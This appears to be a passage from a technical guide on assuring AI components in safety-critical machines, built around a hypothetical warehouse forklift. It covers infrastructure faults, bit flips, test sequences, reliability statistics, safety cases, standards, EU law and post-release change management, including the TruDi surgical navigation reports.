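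The same model can also run at different speeds on different systems. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services that run the same open model, gpt-oss-120B. Their scores on a mathematics competition differed by up to 9.5 points, and the slowest responses took 2.9 times as long on the worst service as on the best. If a camera model that always answered within 0.1 s on its supplier's computer slowed by the same factor in the warehouse, it could take up to 0.29 s, which would exceed the 0.15 s limit in the forklift's original design.

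### Three infrastructure faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three faults that worsened its Claude models' answers for several weeks. All three were in the software and servers that ran the models, not in the models.

| Fault | What went wrong | Effect on answers | Requests affected | Dates in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Some short requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers configured for very long inputs | Lower quality | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | 5 August to mid-September |
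| Corrupted output | A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips gave unlikely tokens a high probability | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | No figure published | 25 August to 2 September |
| Compiler fault | New code exposed a fault in the program that translates software for TPU chips | The most likely token sometimes disappeared from the choices | No figure published | Late August to 12 September |

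A routine change on 29 August to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers worsened the routing error. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some had many, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first.

The compiler fault's history began in December 2024, when Anthropic's engineers noticed that the most likely token was sometimes dropped before the model could choose it. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could differ on which token was most likely. The engineers added a workaround. In August 2025, they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a different fault. A fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain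 model configurations and numbers of requests processed together.

The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the fault's behaviour changed when engineers switched on debugging tools. An interface inventory would have listed the workaround as a safeguard that the project removed, but not the second fault, because nobody knew about it.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company also acknowledges relying too heavily on noisy evaluations. If the routing error sent 0.8% of the requests in a 1,000-question test to the wrong servers, and all eight answers were wrong as a result, the score would fall by 0.8 points. But a score of 80% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.3 points (√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 1,000)), so noise could easily hide a fall of that size.

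Users' complaints were also hard to interpret, because the symptoms differed between platforms and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic said it would start running evaluations continuously on the live service, where they would pass through the same routing as users' requests.

### Faulty chips and flipped bits

A chip can return a wrong result without any error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. Meta (2025) estimates that this now affects about one device in a thousand. At that rate, a group of ten forklifts with one chip each would have about a 1% chance of including a defective chip, and a data centre with 16,000 chips would have 16 defective ones on average. Whether a defective chip makes an error depends on the data and on the chip's temperature, voltage and age, so it can pass its tests for months before it starts to fail. Meta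 tests its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days and also runs very short tests alongside normal work.

Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, studied 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because of silent data corruption. They trained the same models on these machines and on healthy ones. Three of the 15 produced no errors in the first experiment, but those three did produce errors in the next. Comparing results at every step may have prevented some errors, because it reduced the load on the machines, and errors tend to appear under heavy load.

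Most models fine-tuned on the faulty machines did about as well as those from healthy machines, but one scored zero on a reading test where its healthy counterpart scored 91%. The effects could differ on the forklift's computer, because it only runs a finished model, whereas an error during training can persist in the weights. Ma and colleagues found that checksums did not detect the errors reliably. They suggest repeating some of the calculations on a second machine and comparing the results.

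Stored numbers can also change when a bit in memory flips from 0 to 1 or back. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) explains why the position of the bit matters. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, one bit holds the sign, eight hold the exponent and seven hold the fraction. The number 0.5 has a stored exponent of 126. Flipping the highest exponent bit adds 128, which turns 0.5 into 2¹²⁷, about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Flipping a fraction bit changes a number by at most half its value.

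Ko and colleagues simulated bit flips in a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B. When they flipped the highest exponent bit an average of 1.5 times across the whole model, accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing in 10 of 100 trials. Other results look milder because they average over many positions. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 64.0% over 13 benchmarks after one random flip and 61.9% after two in the same weight. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) tested each bit position 500 times and found that flips in the lowest bits were almost harmless, while the highest bits were the most sensitive. Safety engineers have to plan for the rare flip that ruins the model, so the average is a poor guide for them.

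Error-correcting memory repairs one flipped bit in a block of data and detects two, but it can miss three. According to *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026), some cloud providers leave this protection off by default because it uses memory and reduces speed. A team should confirm that the protection is on in the machines that will run the model.

### A sequence of five tests

The forklift's engineers can go through five kinds of test, starting with those that put nobody at risk.

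| Test | Can find | Cannot find | Sign of a false pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying recorded data | Answers that are wrong or late on the warehouse's computer | What would have happened if the forklift had moved differently | A model with a known fault also passes |
| Real hardware with a simulator | Late signals and conflicting commands | Anything the simulator leaves out, such as a wet floor | The real forklift stops in a different distance from the simulated one |
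| Injecting faults | Safeguards that do not respond | Faults that nobody thought to inject | The log shows that the injected fault changed nothing |
| Running in parallel without authority | Errors caused by real dust, clothing and lighting | How workers behave once the model can cancel a stop | Few of the logged stops involve people |
| Staged release | Effects on workers and other machines | Rare failures, and those that appear only in wider use | Complaints rise while scores stay the same |

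#### Replay

The engineers feed recorded camera images and scanner signals to the installed software at their original speed, then check each output and its timing. The recording does not change with the model's output. If the model signals a stop earlier than the forklift stopped on the day of the recording, the images still show the forklift moving, and the rest of the recording no longer matches what would have happened.

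Before relying on a pass, the engineers should run the same recording through the old model, which they know misses people in reflective vests. If the old model passes too, the recording contains too few vests. Anthropic learned a similar lesson and developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken software.

#### Real hardware with a simulator

A hardware-in-the-loop test connects the real computer, safety controller and wiring to a simulator, which sends them signals and moves a simulated forklift in response to their commands. *FaultGene* (2026) describes a set-up for self-driving cars that can delay sensor data, misalign a sensor or flip bits in the processors. The set-up treats an image that arrives too late as lost, so a delay can have the same effect as a broken camera.

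Engineers can look for unsafe interactions in a simulator before the hardware exists. *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search* (Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues, 2018) describes tests of two versions of an industrial self-driving system with four functions: cruise control, traffic sign recognition, pedestrian protection and emergency braking. All four could command the brakes and the throttle, and separate software decided which command to carry out. For example, cruise control might command acceleration to follow the car in front just as pedestrian protection commanded braking for someone stepping into the road.

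The test program varied the positions and speeds of the cars, the pedestrian's path and the thickness of the fog. It kept varying the scenarios that came closest to a dangerous override. On average, it found 5.9 unsafe interactions in one version and 7.2 in the other. The company's engineers, who had already written rules for the conflicts they knew about, confirmed that these faults were real and new to them. The program found more than twice as many as searches that aimed only to run every part of the code or to break a safety requirement. Each scenario had only one pedestrian, one car ahead and one traffic sign, so busier streets could produce other conflicts.

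A simulator also repeats its makers' assumptions. If the forklift's engineers enter a deceleration of 2 m/s², every simulated stop will match their calculations. They need to measure real stops, with and without a load and on a wet floor, to find out whether the simulator is right.

#### Injecting faults

The fallback plan lists faults for the engineers to create, such as a camera model that returns no result, a broken scanner wire or a supervisor who does not reply. They should also combine faults, for example by pressing the bumper while the supervisor is not replying, to check that the brakes hold.

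*Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how fault injection can give a false pass. The researchers flipped two bits in the weights of OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and let it drive a simulated car in traffic. They chose the bits at random in some runs, and in others searched the 100 most influential weights for the flips that most distorted the car's predicted path. They also used STPA to identify when a wrong command would be most dangerous, such as accelerating when the car is already close to the one in front.

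| Flipped bits | Timing | Runs in which the car came too close to the one ahead | Runs in which it left its lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0% | 1% |
| Random | Random | 0.5% | 1% |
| Chosen | Random | 31% | 68% |
| Chosen | Most dangerous moment | 42.25% | 76% |

A team that tried only random flips would have concluded that the system tolerates them. But the higher figures describe a worst case, not the chance that a stray flip causes a crash. The comparison also exaggerates the benefit of choosing the bits, because the random flips changed only sign bits, while the chosen ones could also change exponent bits, which Ko and colleagues found far more damaging. Error-correcting memory would have detected both flips but could not have repaired them.

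Engineers can also inject a wrong decision without simulating its cause. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes recording a driving model's actions on a clear road and replaying them when there are obstacles, so that the car behaves as if the model had missed the obstacles. This tests whether the safeguards work regardless of why the model failed. Safeguards can conflict, so engineers should test them together as well as separately. In simulations in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025), safeguards prevented 19% to 100% of accidents, depending on the fault and which safeguards were active.

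#### Running in parallel without authority

Next, the engineers install the camera model on working forklifts but do not connect its output to the safety controller. The scanner still stops a forklift for any object, and the software records which stops the model would have cancelled. Somebody has to check the video of each of those stops, because the scanner cannot distinguish a worker from plastic wrap.

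This test quickly reveals a poor model. If the model still misses 5% of people, or about one per shift, the chance that it misses no one in five shifts (100 people) is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. But a model that misses 1 person in 1,000 would miss someone only about once in 50 shifts, so a five-shift test would probably not reveal the problem.

#### Staged release

Finally, the engineers let the model cancel stops on one forklift, in one aisle and at low speed. They decide beforehand what would make them withdraw this authority, and practise withdrawing it. A staged release limits how many people a fault can endanger, but it does not protect those people, so it cannot replace the earlier tests.

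Anthropic also released changes to small groups first, but the three faults still reached its users. The routing error affected few requests until the change of 29 August, which did not involve the model. A successful stage is therefore evidence only about the conditions at the time. For example, a trial with one forklift in a quiet aisle will not show what happens when ten forklifts share a wireless network.

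### How much testing is enough

A demand is an occasion when a system has to act, such as a person entering the forklift's field. If each demand fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that *n* demands all succeed is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*.

The forklift's engineers want to show that the model wrongly cancels fewer than 1 in 10,000 stops for a person. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the model could still pass a test by luck. For 95% confidence, they make the test long enough that this would happen no more than 5% of the time:

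(1 − *p*)*ⁿ* = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

The factor of three appears because ln(0.05) is about −3.0 and ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. With *p* = 0.0001, the engineers need about 30,000 demands without a failure. For 99% confidence, the factor is 4.6 and they need about 46,000.

At 20 people per shift, one forklift would need 1,500 shifts to reach 30,000 demands, and ten forklifts would need 150 each. Even then, the forklifts could miss up to about 2 people in 10,000, twice the scanner's own rate, because they miss a person if either the scanner or the model does. Confirming the fault tree's rate of 1 in 10 million would take 30 million demands, or about 137 years for ten forklifts working three shifts a day.

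#### What counts as a demand

*Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* reproduces the figure of 30,000 demands from an international safety standard and explains the assumptions behind it. The demands must be independent, the probability of failure must stay constant, and the observers must notice every failure. If they notice only half the failures, 30,000 demands with no observed failures support a failure rate of 1 in 5,000 rather than 1 in 10,000.

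Engineers can easily overestimate how independent their tests are. The forklift's camera takes 10 images a second, or 30,000 in 50 minutes, but a worker who crosses the aisle in 3 s provides only one demand, even though the crossing spans 30 images. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out that a long run without failures may only mean that the inputs happened to be easy. Engineers who add up the results of ten forklifts also assume that all ten behave alike. A defective chip or a dirty lens would make one worse than the others, so the engineers should record each forklift's results separately.

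#### After a failure

If the system fails during the test, engineers usually fix the fault and start again. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, show that repeating the same test can be too lenient, because even a poor system will eventually pass if it can take the test often enough. Their example is the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The target was a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with 99% confidence, which requires 4,602 simulated demands without a failure.

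Littlewood and Wright therefore count the failure as evidence. If the software fails on the 1,000th demand, it must complete another 5,635 without a failure after the repair. If it fails on the last demand, it needs only 2,033 more, because it has already worked so many times. Their rule does not account for the possibility that a repair introduces a new fault, so it could still be too lenient.

#### After a change

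A change in the environment weakens the evidence from earlier operation, even when the new conditions seem easier. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculate how much of this evidence a team can keep in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*. In their example, a self-driving car has driven without failure in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer. Difficult situations make up 14% of its winter driving and 9% of its summer driving, and the assessor is 90% confident that the car is at least as safe in summer as in winter.

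Even so, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds little. The exact ratio depends on the example's assumptions, so the forklift's engineers could not apply it directly to a second warehouse. They would need to compare how often people crouch, wear reflective vests or walk through dust in each building, and then collect new demands in the second.

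Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the system itself, such as software updates, for later work. If the supplier retrains the camera model again after the 150 shifts, the engineers' evidence from 30,000 demands will be about a model they no longer use. They will have to start counting from zero unless they can justify carrying some of that evidence over.

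## Judging the safety case against standards and law

The forklift's engineers have hazard tables, test logs and records of thousands of demands. Someone who did not build the forklift, such as a regulator, an insurer or the warehouse's safety manager, has to decide whether these show that it is safe. A safety case organises the material for that decision. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

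The claim in a safety case states what is safe, where and to what degree. The evidence is test results, calculations and analyses. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, which test reports alone do not do.

### A safety case for the redesigned forklift

Suppose the engineers of the hypothetical forklift no longer let the camera model cancel a stop. The scanner again stops the forklift for any object. The model only classifies the object afterwards, and if it is plastic wrap, the software messages a cleaner, who comes to remove it sooner.

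The claim is that in this warehouse, at up to 2 m/s (1.5 m/s with a raised load), the forklift stops before touching a person standing still in its path, with at most 1 failure in 5,000 encounters.

The argument is that the forklift can hit such a person only if it fails to detect them, brakes too late, needs too much distance to stop, or starts again too soon. The evidence in the table, also invented, addresses each possibility.

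| Possible failure | Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No detection | The scanner misses fewer than 1 person in 5,000 | 6 misses in 60,000 passes of a test dummy |
| Late braking | Braking begins within 0.25 s, whatever the camera model does | Timed tests with the model disconnected, slow and wrong |
| Too much distance | The forklift stops within the 1.5 m field | 200 measured stops, the longest 1.3 m |
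| Early restart | The brakes hold until the field has been clear for 2 s | The test with a crouching dummy |

Six misses in 60,000 is a rate of 1 in 10,000, but the scanner's true miss rate could be higher if it missed fewer than usual by chance. The engineers can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below 1 in 5,000, so they claim only that. None of the sub-claims depends on the camera model being right.

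### Looking for the assumption that defeats the claim

An assessor can start by applying the rule of three from the testing calculations. Two hundred stops without an overrun show only that fewer than 1 stop in 67 overruns (3 ÷ 200 = 1.5%). This is far too weak to support a rate of 1 in 5,000, so the engineers would need to add a physical argument, for example that the brakes are consistent enough for the 0.2 m margin to cover nearly every stop.

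The next step is to look for assumptions that the case does not mention.

| Assumption | How it could be false | Result | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The floor is dry | A leak halves the deceleration | The forklift hits a person 1.5 m ahead at 1.2 m/s | Limit the speed to 1.6 m/s on wet floors |
| People enter the field at its far edge | A worker steps out from between racks, 0.8 m ahead | The forklift hits the worker at 1.3 m/s | Limit the speed to 1.6 m/s near gaps |
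| The scanner is on | The night shift bypasses it to get past plastic wrap | The forklift hits a person at 2 m/s | Allow only manual driving without the scanner |
| Nobody is beside the forklift when it restarts | A cleaner kneels there to pull out the wrap | The forklift moves off 2 s after the field clears | Require a person at the forklift to restart it |

Wrongly assuming that the scanner is on is the most dangerous error, because without the scanner the forklift has no automatic way to detect anyone. The camera model would not help, since it assesses an image only when the scanner's signal changes. The last row shows that the model can contribute to a hazard even in its reduced role. It correctly recognises the wrap, and a cleaner responding to its message enters an area the scanner does not cover.

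Computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby want this kind of attack to be part of the safety case. In their approach, Assurance 2.0, a doubt that could overturn a claim is a "defeater". The people writing the case record each defeater and then either refute it with evidence, change the design or openly accept the remaining risk, so a reader can see which doubts they considered. Limiting the forklift's speed to 1.6 m/s answers each of the first two doubts on its own, but not the combination, in which a worker steps out 0.8 m ahead on a wet floor. The engineers would have to record that risk or reduce the speed further.

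*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) also argues that engineers should aim for "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI". Bloomfield and Rushby hold that testing is not enough, because an assessor needs to know how a system works, how it fails and why it has the properties that safety requires. Nobody knows enough of this about a learned model, so they recommend treating the model as an untrusted black box and checking it from outside while it runs. The redesigned forklift follows this advice. The advice is harder to follow when only another AI model can do the checking, which they acknowledge is often true for perception. In those cases, they want the checking model to differ from the one it monitors, so that the two are less likely to make the same errors.

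### AMLAS: a case for the learned component

Two methods from the University of York help teams build safety cases for AI. One of them, AMLAS, covers a single machine-learning component. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) divide the work into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment.

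In AMLAS, the team starts with the safety requirements for the whole system, assigns some of them to the component and translates these into measurable requirements. In one example, a car's detector must identify and correctly locate pedestrians at a crossing 50 m away. For the model, this means the box it draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to an emergency-braking component and counts 34 pieces of safety evidence that the process produces. AMLAS mainly addresses models that learn from labelled examples, but *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) extends it to reinforcement learning.

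An AMLAS case explicitly assumes that the component's requirements are right, and the evidence for this belongs in the safety case for the whole system. If the forklift's engineers had never written the 0.25 s requirement, the original camera model could have had a complete AMLAS case and still made the forklift stop too late. With that requirement, the deployment stage should have revealed the problem, because the team has to test the model on its intended hardware and check the delay. The team must also check that its assumptions still hold during operation. For example, a car whose pedestrian detector works only in daylight has to measure the light and hand over to a driver when it gets too dark.

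The delay needs checking again after every improvement, because an improvement can lengthen it. In one of the guide's suggestions, Hawkins and colleagues describe a pedestrian detector that cannot reach 80% accuracy on every image, so the system uses the majority result from several consecutive images. If a model were right 80% of the time and its errors were independent, a majority of five images would be right 94% of the time. The errors would not be independent, though, because a model that cannot recognise a reflective vest will probably miss it in all five images. Waiting for five images also adds delay. The forklift's camera takes 10 images a second, so the fifth arrives 0.4 s after the first, and the forklift travels 0.8 m in that time.

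The guide also allows a team to set less demanding requirements for the model when a conventional part provides redundancy. In the redesigned forklift, the scanner handles all the detection of people, so the camera model needs little safety evidence of its own.

### SACE: a case for the whole machine

SACE covers an autonomous system and its surroundings, and relies on AMLAS for learned components. A team using SACE has to argue that the system is safe in the conditions it was designed for and remains safe if it leaves them. The team has to describe these conditions specifically enough to reveal hazards. For an office robot, "doors" is too vague, because a lidar sensor may not detect a translucent one.

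For each decision the system makes, the team then compares the real situation with the system's representation of it and lists what could happen under each option. Hawkins and colleagues include interactions outside the system's task, so the forklift's engineers would have to consider visitors and cleaners as well as the workers who load pallets.

SACE is limited for the forklift because it covers only work done before the system enters service, does not address several machines working together, and takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given. If each forklift encounters 20 people per shift, ten forklifts have 200 encounters per shift, and a miss rate of 1 in 5,000 would mean one miss every 25 shifts. Most people would step out of the way, but the warehouse could still be dangerous even if the claim is true. AMLAS suggests using an existing system as one possible benchmark. The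 redesigned forklift detects people as well as the original did, since it has the same scanner, but this does not show that the original was safe enough.

### What the main standards cover

An assessor must also check the case against any standards that a law, contract or customer specifies. The table lists the main standards and how each treats the rest of the system.

| Standard | Published | Subject | Interaction with the rest of the system |
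|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | 2010 (second edition) | Electronic and programmable safety functions in any industry | Hazard analysis includes the equipment under control, and engineers must analyse the effects of changes |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | 2024 | AI and functional safety | Describes conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, but sets no requirements |
| ISO 26262 | 2018 (second edition) | Malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles | Includes interactions between these systems when their behaviour is faulty |
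| ISO 21448 | 2022 | Hazards in road vehicles without a malfunction | Includes gaps in specifications, limits of sensors and algorithms, and foreseeable misuse |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | AI in road vehicles | Connects the safety of AI elements to that of the vehicle |
| UL 4600 | 2023 (third edition) | Safety cases for autonomous products | Requires an argument and evidence about the whole product |

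These dates may no longer be current, because committees have been revising IEC 61508 and ISO 26262, and ISO and IEC have been preparing a fuller document to follow TR 5469. An assessor should check the publishers' catalogues for newer editions and confirm which edition the law or contract names.

ISO 21448 comes closest to covering interaction hazards. If the original forklift were a car, its late stop would be hard to analyse under ISO 26262 alone, because every part met its specification. Under ISO 21448, the missing limit on reaction time would be a gap in the specification, and the engineers would have to look for situations in which it caused harm. Carmakers need both standards because parts can also break.

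Forklift engineers would start with IEC 61508 and ISO 3691-4, a standard for driverless industrial trucks, because forklifts are not road vehicles. They could still borrow methods from the car standards. TR 5469 is also useful because it describes the arrangement used in the redesigned forklift, which has a conventional scanner that does not depend on the AI.

The standards differ in how much they rely on safety cases. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) describes safety cases as mandatory under ISO 26262. In UL 4600, the safety case is the central document. According to the National Academies, it must support each claim with evidence and reasoning, and it covers design decisions, risk assessments, tests and safeguards. This makes it easier for an assessor to find gaps in the argument, but the case can still omit a hazard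 that nobody thought of, such as a cleaner working beside a forklift.

### Guidance for industrial control systems

Factories, power stations and waterworks run on operational technology, the hardware and software that control physical processes. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from seven countries published advice on adding AI to it. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* addresses several of the problems that general ethics guidelines leave out. It warns that AI may be too slow for a control process, that older equipment may lack standard data formats and that closer links between actions can let failures spread.

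CISA recommends that operators test AI for delay and compatibility, preferably away from live equipment, and make sure every process can return to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should also ask suppliers for the right to switch AI features off. Where possible, the control network should send data out to the AI, so that the AI needs no permanent access. CISA also says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

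The agencies also want operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decision. This works for a slow process such as filling a reservoir, but the forklift's brakes have to act before anyone could respond, so a conventional safeguard has to take the person's place.

The guidance includes a fictional assessment of an AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. Its requirement that data collection use no more than 80% of the network's capacity is a good example of protecting an existing system. But the only risk it lists for wrong predictions is that staff might replace equipment too early. It omits the more dangerous possibility that the AI misses a failing generator after staff have cut back their own inspections, although CISA warns elsewhere about relying too much on AI. Assessors should look for the same omission in real cases, because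 project teams tend to describe risks in terms of the benefit they hope for.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places its most demanding requirements on "high-risk" AI systems. These include AI used as a safety component of a product covered by certain EU product laws, if an outside body must assess the product. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which took effect in July 2026, changed the definition of a safety component and postponed the high-risk requirements.

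A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure or malfunction would endanger them. AI used only for efficiency or convenience does not qualify unless its failure would be dangerous. The table applies this definition to three versions of the invented forklift's camera model.

| Role of the camera model | Purpose | Danger if it fails | Safety component? |
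|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels stops for objects that are not people | Efficiency | The forklift hits a worker | Yes |
| Stops the forklift for people the scanner misses | Safety | The forklift loses a safeguard | Yes |
| Sends a cleaner to remove plastic wrap | Efficiency | The wrap stays in the aisle | Probably not |

The definition works well for the first version, which its manufacturer might otherwise describe as a way to save time. It works less well for interaction hazards, because it refers to purpose, failure and malfunction, but the model in the last row puts a cleaner at risk when it works correctly. The manufacturer would still have to address this hazard under the general safety rules for machinery.

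The European Commission now has to add requirements for high-risk AI systems to the Machinery Regulation, the EU's product safety law for machines. These will correspond to the AI Act's requirements, which will not apply to machinery directly. EUROGIP, a French organisation that monitors workplace risks in Europe, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that a manufacturer should then need one conformity assessment instead of two. It gives vision systems that detect people as an example of AI that affects a machine's safety. EUROGIP cautions that the result depends on what the Commission writes.

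| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the older Machinery Directive |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act requirements for AI safety components in other regulated products, such as medical devices and toys |
| By 2 August 2028 | The new AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation |

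The rules for AI in regulated products were originally due to apply from 2 August 2027, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For the first year and a half of the Machinery Regulation, a forklift may therefore have to meet only the regulation's general safety requirements, which already cover software and autonomous machines.

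Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its parts must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Such an agreement could help the three companies in the hypothetical forklift example, none of which could tell whether the model's delay was safe. But this duty may not carry over to machinery, because the article that contains it is not on the list of provisions that the Commission must reflect in the Machinery Regulation. Until the Commission adds a similar duty, a buyer should put the exchange of information in the contract.

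### Whether safety cases improve safety

Critics object that safety case writers start with the conclusion and then look for evidence to support it. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists this confirmation bias among the published criticisms, along with poor guidance on building arguments, weak treatment of uncertainty and dependence on a good regulatory culture. Leveson, a prominent critic, argues that engineers should try to show that a system is unsafe.

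The critics' best-known evidence is the loss of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recently completed safety case. In his official 2009 review, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the case had missed serious dangers and that the people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. He still wanted safety cases, but shorter, easier to understand and written by people closer to the aircraft, and he proposed calling them "risk cases".

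Supporters of safety cases rely largely on expert judgement. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) quotes a NASA report that calls them the most suitable way to present arguments and evidence about increasingly autonomous systems. The paper also notes that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on machine learning did not explicitly mention them. Supporters can also point to Britain's offshore oil industry, which has had to produce safety cases since the inquiry into Piper Alpha, a platform fire that killed 167 people in 1988. But the industry's equipment, inspections and regulator changed in the same period, so nobody can tell from its record how much the safety cases contributed.

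Neither side's evidence compares similar projects with and without a safety case. The Nimrod safety case shows that false reassurance is possible, but not how common it is. An assessor can at least check for the same problem by asking when the engineers wrote the case and what they changed because of it. For the hypothetical forklift, those changes should include lower speed limits, a rule for driving without the scanner and a restart that needs a person. If the engineers wrote the case after finishing the design and changed nothing because of it, the assessor has good reason to repeat the search for hazards independently.

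## Managing changes after release

A safety case covers one system in one set of conditions, and both change once the system is in use. Suppliers retrain models, technicians replace worn parts and managers find new uses for a machine. Change-impact analysis means working out, before making a change, what else in the system it could affect. The analysis has to cover changes around the AI component as well as changes to the model, because a new load or floor surface can also invalidate the safety evidence.

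### A procedure for each change

1. Describe the change, the reason for it and the exact version of every part involved.
2. Find those parts in the interface inventory and the control structure, and trace what they affect until nothing further along can injure anyone or do permanent damage.
3. Reopen every hazard, unsafe control action and FMEA row that depends on something the change alters, and look for new ones.
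4. Repeat the tests behind each affected claim in the safety case. Also test some functions that nobody meant to change, such as the older Waymo feature that moved cars past school buses after a software release.
5. Release the change in stages.
6. Keep a tested way to undo the change, and record when it will stop working.
7. Write down the warning signs that would make the team undo the change, and name the person who will watch for them.

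Suppose the example warehouse starts storing heavier goods. Nobody changes the forklift or its software, but the forklift brakes at 1.6 m/s² instead of 2 m/s² when carrying the heaviest new load.

| Affected item | Before | With the heavier load | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated stopping distance at 2 m/s | 1.2 m | 1.45 m | Only 0.05 m to spare in the 1.5 m field |
| Longest safe reaction time | 0.25 s | 0.125 s | The written requirement is too lenient |
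| Deceleration that tips a raised load | 1.6 m/s² | 1.3 m/s² | Still above the 1 m/s² used with a raised load |
| 200 measured stops | Longest 1.3 m | No evidence | The engineers must measure again |

In the original tests, the longest stopping distance was 0.1 m more than calculated. With the same excess, the forklift would now travel 1.55 m before stopping, which is past the edge of its field. If the engineers lower the top speed to 1.8 m/s, the calculated stopping distance returns to 1.2 m and the old requirement of 0.25 s is strict enough again.

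They try the heavier loads on one forklift first and agree on two warning signs. One is any stopping distance over 1.35 m. The other is fewer than 15 scanner stops in a day shift, when 30 is normal, because workers who have fallen behind at the lower speed may have started to bypass the scanner. They can reverse the change by sending the heavy goods to another building, but only while that building has space.

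### Adding AI to a surgical navigation system

The TruDi Navigation System shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021, about three years after the system went on sale, its seller Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that its software would use machine learning. According to Acclarent, the new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

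According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, published in February 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury involving TruDi before the change. Afterwards, it received at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and adverse events. At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, according to the reports. Most of the reports alleged that the system misinformed surgeons about the location of their instruments. Two of the patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

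Reports rose from about 2.7 a year (eight in three years) to 25 a year (100 in four years), roughly nine times as many. But the number of operations could have grown too. Suppose, with invented figures, that surgeons used TruDi in 1,000 operations a year before the change and 9,000 a year after it. The rate would then be almost the same, at about 2.7 reports per 1,000 operations before and 2.8 after.

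The reports have other weaknesses as evidence of cause. They often lack detail, and the FDA sometimes receives several about one incident. The FDA cautions that the reports alone cannot establish blame. Hospitals and patients may also report more problems once a device has attracted attention. A comparison of the years before and after 2021 cannot separate the effect of AI from the effects of other later changes in the software, the instruments and the surgeons' habits.

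Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. It said there is "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the system, its AI and any alleged injury.

Both stroke patients have sued, and Acclarent has denied their allegations. One lawsuit alleges that the company ignored a surgeon's warning about unresolved problems and set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not establish whether the surgeon gave that warning, and a court order kept reporters from reviewing the material filed to support the claims.

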